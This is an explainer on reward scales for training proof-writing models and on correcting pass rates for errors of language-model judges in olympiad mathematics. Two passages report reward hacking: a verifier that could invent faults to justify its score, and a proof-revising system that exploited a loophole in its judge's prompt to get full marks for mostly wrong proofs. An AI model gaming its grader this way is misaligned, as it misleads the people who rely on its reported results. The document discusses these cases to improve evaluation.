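If all the proofs of a problem get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose eight proofs deserve 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. With a pass/fail reward, they all fail and get the same reward. With the full scale, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is √2. The proof worth 4 gets an advantage of about 1.8 and each proof worth 0 gets about −1.1, so the model learns from its most promising attempt.

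The same formula can magnify a judge's mistakes. If eight proofs all deserve 1 and the judge gives one of them 2, that proof gets an advantage of about 2.6, more than the genuinely better proof received in the other group. A pass/fail judge that wrongly passes one of eight failing proofs has the same effect, but its errors matter only when they move a proof across the pass mark. The full scale therefore provides a signal on more problems but also adds noise on more of them.

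Fine rewards also let a judge's consistent leniency cancel out. If a judge gives every solution to a problem one point too many, the mean rises by a point too, so the advantages, which depend on each score's difference from the mean, stay the same. *QED-Nano* therefore subtracted each problem's mean score before measuring the error of possible judges. With a pass/fail reward the leniency wouldn't cancel, because a solution that deserved a 5 would get a 6 and pass.

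Recent systems have used rewards of varying fineness.

| System | Reward for a proof |
| --- | --- |
| QED-Nano | Whole numbers from 0 to 7 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 0, 0.5 or 1, plus a reward for accurate self-assessment |
| Nemotron (IMO 2026) | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| SU-01 | 0 or 1 |

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. A proof that gets 0.5 could earn either a 5 or a 6 on the 0–7 scale, so that score doesn't determine whether the proof would pass at a cutoff of six.

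They first trained a model, called the verifier, to grade proofs that experts had scored. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. The verifier could therefore get full reward by giving the right score and inventing faults to justify it. To prevent this, they trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating.

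The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. If its reply is in the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the checking model's rating of the self-assessment, from 0 to 1. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A proof worth 0.5 earns 0.62 if the model describes its faults accurately, but at most 0.50 if the model calls it complete. A worthless proof earns 0.24 with an accurate admission of failure and nothing with a claim of success. This gives the model a reason to admit failure, which the models in the Open Proof Corpus rarely did.

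The Nemotron developers kept the three-level proof score and dropped the reward for self-assessment. They chose 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which makes groups with identical rewards less likely. They also used a sampling method that compensates for any that occur. On a 30-problem test where each version of the model wrote, judged and revised its own proofs, the trained version earned 180 of 210 points and the original earned 162.

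QED-Nano is a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. Its judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each proof with a problem-specific marking scheme. *QED-Nano* argues that such detailed rewards encourage gradual improvement where pass/fail rewards would give little guidance. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on ProofBench from 33.3% to 44.9%, but on IMO-ProofBench only from 39.5% to 40.0%. The researchers didn't train a version with a coarser reward, so these results can't show how much the scale helped.

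The coarsest rewards also produced a strong model. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained SU-01 in several stages. After training it on rigorous solutions, they rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its score on the advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench rose from 14.8% to 25.2%, even though this reward didn't distinguish sound solutions from answers that were right by coincidence. They then used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade complete proofs as pass or fail, and the score rose to 38.1%.

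That last stage included two other changes that help when passes are rare. If only one solution in a group of eight passed, the system stored it and trained on it again later. If fewer than half passed, the system turned the failed ones into exercises in finding and repairing errors. The 12.9-point gain therefore reflects the whole stage, and nobody has reported how the same model would have done with a 0–7 reward.

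The closest direct comparison of pass/fail and finer rewards uses formal proofs in Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) found that when only complete success was rewarded, the model improved slowly and plateaued fairly low, while rewards for individual steps helped. Lean checks each step exactly, so those finer rewards had none of the noise of a language-model judge. They also identified where a proof went wrong, which a single score from 0 to 7 does not.

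Outside mathematics, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares detailed rewards with binary ones for a small Qwen model. But it resamples groups with identical rewards only in the detailed version and deliberately lets the binary version stall. Developers who use coarse rewards in practice, such as Nemotron's, take steps to avoid that stall, so a fair test would give both versions the same remedy.

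## What judge errors do to a reported pass rate

Published results often give only the share of each system's solutions that the judge passed. False passes raise this share and false fails lower it. The two rarely cancel out, and which has the larger effect depends on how good the system is.

### From error rates to a pass rate

A judge's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of human passes that the judge also passes. Its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of human fails that it also fails. Suppose human graders would pass a share p of a system's solutions. The judge passes a share Se of those, and wrongly passes a share 1 − Sp of the rest. The reported pass rate q is therefore

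q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Grayzel's three cheap judges provide realistic values. Of the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, humans had passed 341 and failed 659.

| Consensus rule | True passes | False passes | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 311 | 107 | 311/341 = 0.912 | 552/659 = 0.838 |
| Unanimity | 265 | 45 | 265/341 = 0.777 | 614/659 = 0.932 |

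If these error rates held for every system, the reported pass rates would be as follows.

| True pass rate | Reported, majority vote | Reported, unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 35% | 25% |
| 50% | 54% | 42% |
| 75% | 72% | 60% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% |

A weak system produces many bad solutions that the judge might wrongly pass and few good ones that it might wrongly fail, so false passes outnumber false fails and the reported pass rate is too high. For a strong system, false fails outnumber false passes and the reported rate is too low. The errors cancel when the true pass rate is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), where Se is the share of good solutions the judge passes and Sp is the share of bad solutions it fails. This is about 65% for majority vote and 23% for unanimity.

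Judge errors also shrink the reported differences between systems. When the true rate rises by 10 points, the reported rate rises by only 10 · (Se + Sp − 1), or about 7 points under either rule. The multiplier Se + Sp − 1, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human ones.

### Strong systems and the 2026 IMO

False fails matter more now that the best systems solve nearly every olympiad problem. Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the July 2026 IMO, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. In an unofficial test, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other AI models and reported 42 points for each.

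Suppose a system writes six solutions that human graders would all pass. If the judges' errors on different problems are independent, majority vote passes all six with probability 0.912⁶, or about 58%. If a pass requires a unanimous vote, the probability is 22%. Flawless solutions are probably easier to recognise than those worth 6, so the true probabilities may be higher when all six are flawless. Even then, a cheap panel could easily report only five passes.

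Official grading revealed a smaller error in the other direction. Model judges had put the Nemotron system's total about two points too high, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* traces the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6. The judges gave those two solutions only about four points combined, so neither would have passed at a cutoff of six, and the error did not change the number of passes.

### Working backwards from the reported rate

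A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. If the reported pass rate is 50%, the corrected rate is (0.5 − 0.162)/0.750, or 45%, under majority vote and 61% under unanimity.

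The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a researcher has n judged solutions and takes the error rates from a separate set in which humans failed m₀ solutions and passed m₁. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term is the uncertainty from the limited number of judged solutions, and the other two come from estimating specificity and sensitivity. With 60 judged solutions and a reported rate of 50%, the usual 95% interval is about 13 points either way, and correcting with the majority-vote figures widens it to about 17. Nearly all of the extra width comes from dividing by J².

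The formula can also give impossible results. With the majority-vote figures, any reported rate above 91.2% gives a corrected rate above 100%. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of judges that compare pairs of answers, 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. For 28 of those, the whole 95% interval was above 100%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The study keeps the uncorrected figures as its main results.

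If people have to grade some solutions anyway, they could grade a sample of the system's own solutions and report that pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when this is more precise than using the same number of human grades to correct a judge. By their condition for large samples, correcting Grayzel's majority vote is more precise only if the true pass rate is between about 30% and 79%. For unanimity, the range is about 23% to 55%. Both ranges assume that the judge can grade an unlimited number of solutions.

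If a system's true pass rate is 95%, estimating it directly from 100 human grades gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Using the same grades to correct the majority vote of a cheap panel of model judges raises the standard error to nearly 4 points. For the strongest systems, it is therefore better to have people grade solutions than to correct the panel's verdicts.

### Error rates that don't carry over

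The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new solutions as on the human-graded ones. This can be nearly true within one collection. Grayzel set aside 600 of the 1,000 solutions before exploring the data. Majority vote had a sensitivity of 0.923 and a specificity of 0.844 on these, compared with 0.892 and 0.829 on the other 400, but both groups came from the same 30 problems.

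Grayzel then ran the same judges on ProofBench, with the same prompt and settings. The rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge or rule | Sensitivity, IMO-GradingBench | Sensitivity, ProofBench | Specificity, IMO-GradingBench | Specificity, ProofBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.889 | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.812 | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.953 |
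| Gemma-4-31B | 0.953 | 0.851 | 0.722 | 0.918 |
| Majority vote | 0.912 | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.938 |
| Unanimity | 0.777 | 0.585 | 0.932 | 0.979 |

Every judge passed fewer solutions of both kinds on ProofBench. The judges' ranking by kappa also reversed, with Gemma moving from lowest to highest and DeepSeek from highest to lowest.

Correcting the ProofBench pass rates with judge error rates measured on IMO-GradingBench would have made them less accurate. Majority vote passed 98 of the 435 ProofBench solutions, or 22.5%, close to the experts' 21.6%, but the correction changes this to 8.4%. Requiring a unanimous vote gave a pass rate of 14.3%, which the correction lowers to 10.5%, also further from the experts' rate.

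One reason for the change is that specificity depends on how close the failing solutions are to passing. On IMO-GradingBench, the unanimous panel passed about 20% of the solutions that humans had scored 4 or 5, but under 3% of those scored below 4. A judge's specificity is therefore lower for a system that often comes close to passing than for one whose failures are worthless.

This makes the earlier figures for weak systems less reliable. If a system's true pass rate is 5% and all its failures are worthless, the reported rate under unanimity would be about 6% instead of 10%.

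The distribution of failing scores also matters when comparing two systems. Suppose both truly pass half the time, but one system's failures all score 4 or 5 and the other's all score lower. Requiring unanimity would put the first about 9 percentage points ahead. Applying the same correction to both would widen this false lead to about 12 points, because the correction divides the difference by J.

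Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A distortion this large is less likely with Grayzel's panels, which had a J above 0.7 on IMO-GradingBench, but the same mechanism applies.

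Judge errors are a particular risk for systems that revise their work until a judge approves it. Dang and colleagues discuss one such system, by Huang and Yang, which rewrites a proof in response to its own judge's criticism. On 28 of the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, it produced a solution that this judge scored 7 in five independent runs. A grader with a reference solution rated most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the problem to a loophole in the judge's prompt.

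If a system exploits its judge, the judge's specificity on ordinary solutions would be a poor guide to how reliably it rejects that system's wrong solutions. Dang and colleagues suggest treating a gap between human and automatic scores as a possible sign of such exploitation. Experts graded two full runs of the team's system without knowing the automatic scores, and their scores were similar to ProofAutoGrader's.

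### Variation between runs

A judge's error rate can also change from one run to the next. Grayzel graded the same 200 solutions four times with each cheap judge. DeepSeek's pass agreement ranged from 0.860 to 0.905, a difference of about nine solutions, and GPT-OSS's ranged from 0.829 to 0.875. Gemma and both consensus rules were steadier. Unanimity had the highest average agreement, 0.902, and the smallest standard deviation, 0.009.

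Some of this variation comes from the ordinary randomness of language models. The service that Grayzel used also sends each request to one of several companies that host the model, and their setups may differ. One company handled about 93% of the requests to Gemma, while ten shared the requests to DeepSeek, whose grades varied most. Three judges are too few to establish a connection between the number of hosts and the variation, but researchers can remove this possible source of variation by choosing one host and recording which one they used.

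### Choosing a consensus rule

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority can only turn passes into fails, so it removes false passes and adds false fails. On IMO-GradingBench, this change removed 62 false passes and added 46 false fails. The net gain was 16 correct verdicts in 1,000, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The gain also depends on the share of solutions that humans would pass. With these error rates, unanimity gives higher pass agreement than majority vote only if that share is below about 41%. On ProofBench, unanimity rejected more good solutions and had fewer false passes to remove, so the break-even point falls to about 15%. Humans passed 21.6% of the solutions there, so majority vote had the higher agreement, 0.913 against 0.894.

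Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity only while analysing the data, and predicted before grading the 600 reserved solutions that it would score higher than majority vote, but the two tied at 0.873. Unanimity still produced fewer false passes than majority vote, and more false fails, on both the reserved solutions and ProofBench. It therefore suits a researcher who wants to avoid crediting bad proofs, but it is a poor choice for measuring a system that solves nearly everything.

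Adding judges helps only if they catch different mistakes. Across all 1,000 solutions, requiring Gemma's approval as well as DeepSeek's and GPT-OSS's changed only one verdict. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, one version of Nemotron accepted eight proofs that a panel of outside models judged incorrect, and a second version rejected six of them. Of the proofs that both versions accepted, a third, more lenient version rejected only two, both correct.

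All three versions also gave full marks, in all eight of their runs, to a proof with an invalid argument about swapping columns, whose conclusion has an explicit counterexample. Since the runs all agreed, no voting rule could have caught the error.

Grayzel's three judges together cost about $8.65 per thousand solutions. That is five times as much as GPT-OSS alone, but a quarter as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.7. Running one cheap judge three times, the remedy for leniency described earlier, costs about $5 to $11 per thousand solutions.

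### How precise a pass rate is

Solutions to the same problem aren't independent, and treating them as if they were overstates the precision of a result.

The usual remedy is a *bootstrap* that resamples whole problems. For a test with 30 problems, a program draws 30 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every solution to each problem drawn. It then recalculates the pass rate or error rate. The program repeats the whole process thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

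In the Nemotron study, the rule requiring 12 favourable judgements out of 16 accepted 25.4% of the 177 incorrect proofs. Treating the proofs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 32%. But the proofs came from a set of 30 problems, and resampling whole problems gave a much wider interval, 10.5% to 42.3%. The 177 proofs were about as informative as 29 independent ones.

For a corrected pass rate, Fiedler resamples the human-graded solutions as well as the judged ones. When comparing two systems, the program should draw the same problems for both, so that an unusually hard selection affects them equally.

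### Human audits

Researchers can also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded proofs with a cutoff of five, and a panel of IMO medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of 50. That is good evidence that the judge was mostly right, but with only 50 proofs the true agreement rate could be from about 87% to 99%. Researchers also can't correct a pass rate with a single agreement figure, because it doesn't separate false passes from false fails.

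In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), a frontier model checked each IMO 2026 proof, which a different model had written, and three past medallists reviewed the checks. Reviewing a check should take less time than grading from scratch, but reviewers who see the model's verdict first may be more likely to agree with it.

People can audit verdicts much more efficiently by regrading the ones most likely to be wrong. For a system that truly passes 95% of the time, majority vote fails about 12.5% of solutions, and two-thirds of those fails are mistakes. If people regraded only the fails, they would read an eighth of the solutions and raise the reported rate from 87% to nearly 96%. For a system that truly passes 5% of the time, it would be more efficient to regrade the passes, because about three-quarters of them would be false.

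These calculations again use the error rates from IMO-GradingBench and assume that the human graders are always right. If human graders wrongly fail even 2% or 3% of good proofs, an audit can't reliably distinguish a system that passes 97% of the time from one that passes every time.

### Combining human and judge grades

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human grades on a random sample of the tested system's solutions to correct the judge's pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of a system's 1,000 solutions. People grade a random 100 of them and pass 94, while the judge passed 89. The judge's pass rate on the sample was five points too low, so the corrected estimate is 90 + 5 = 95%.

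A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. In the same example, the estimate is 94 + λ(90 − 89), where the program chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human result. By contrast, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because it divides by J, which is then close to zero.

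*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which estimators of this type have a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. In Fiedler's biology comparison, only PPI++ put the right model ahead, although it exaggerated the lead.

The drawback of prediction-powered inference is that people must grade solutions from every new system. Lee and colleagues show that it also becomes biased if the human-graded solutions have a different pass rate from the rest, even when the judge's error rates are the same. This difference in pass rates doesn't bias the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

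*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a method that converts detailed judge scores into predicted human grades. The method needed fewer human grades than Rogan–Gladen, but was off by up to 14 points when the pass rates didn't match. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below one point.

Another approach is to let the judge's error rates differ between groups of solutions, as in an extension of the method from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). This could help with olympiad proofs, where the judge's error rates may differ between near misses and worthless attempts. Nobody seems to have tested any of these corrections on proofs scored from 0 to 7.

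### What Lean can replace

If a system writes its proof in Lean, no judge has to decide whether the argument is valid. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, describes a grader that uses no language model and the checks it needs to be reliable. The grader confirms that the submission proves the reference statement and not an easier one. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so that a solver can't assume the result, and a second checker must also accept the proof.

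A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that this statement expresses the original problem. When a problem asks for an answer, the grader also has to require an explicit answer as well as a valid proof. Otherwise, for the functional equation whose solution is g(x) = 5x, a solver could answer "the set of all functions that satisfy the conditions", and Lean would accept a trivial proof that this is correct.

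A model can translate a prose solution into Lean, but it may repair a gap or leave out part of the argument. *Magenta* (2026) dealt with this on the 2026 IMO problems by adding a language-model judge after the formal check. The judge compared the written solution with the Lean proof and rejected it if the formal version left out something important. This brings back some of the judge error that Lean was meant to remove, although comparing two arguments may be easier than finding a flaw in one.

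A written solution may be correct even if no Lean proof is available, because the translation may have failed. Formal checking has therefore tended to produce few false passes and many false fails. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Benchmarks* that formal proofs are substantially harder for models to write, and that some recent systems cost over $50 per problem.

The difficulty is shrinking, at least for contest problems. The system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO in Lean and all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalised Putnam problems. Its IMO scoring was all or nothing, as is usual with Lean, so a proof with one small unproved step would get no credit, while a human grader might give it 6 and pass it.
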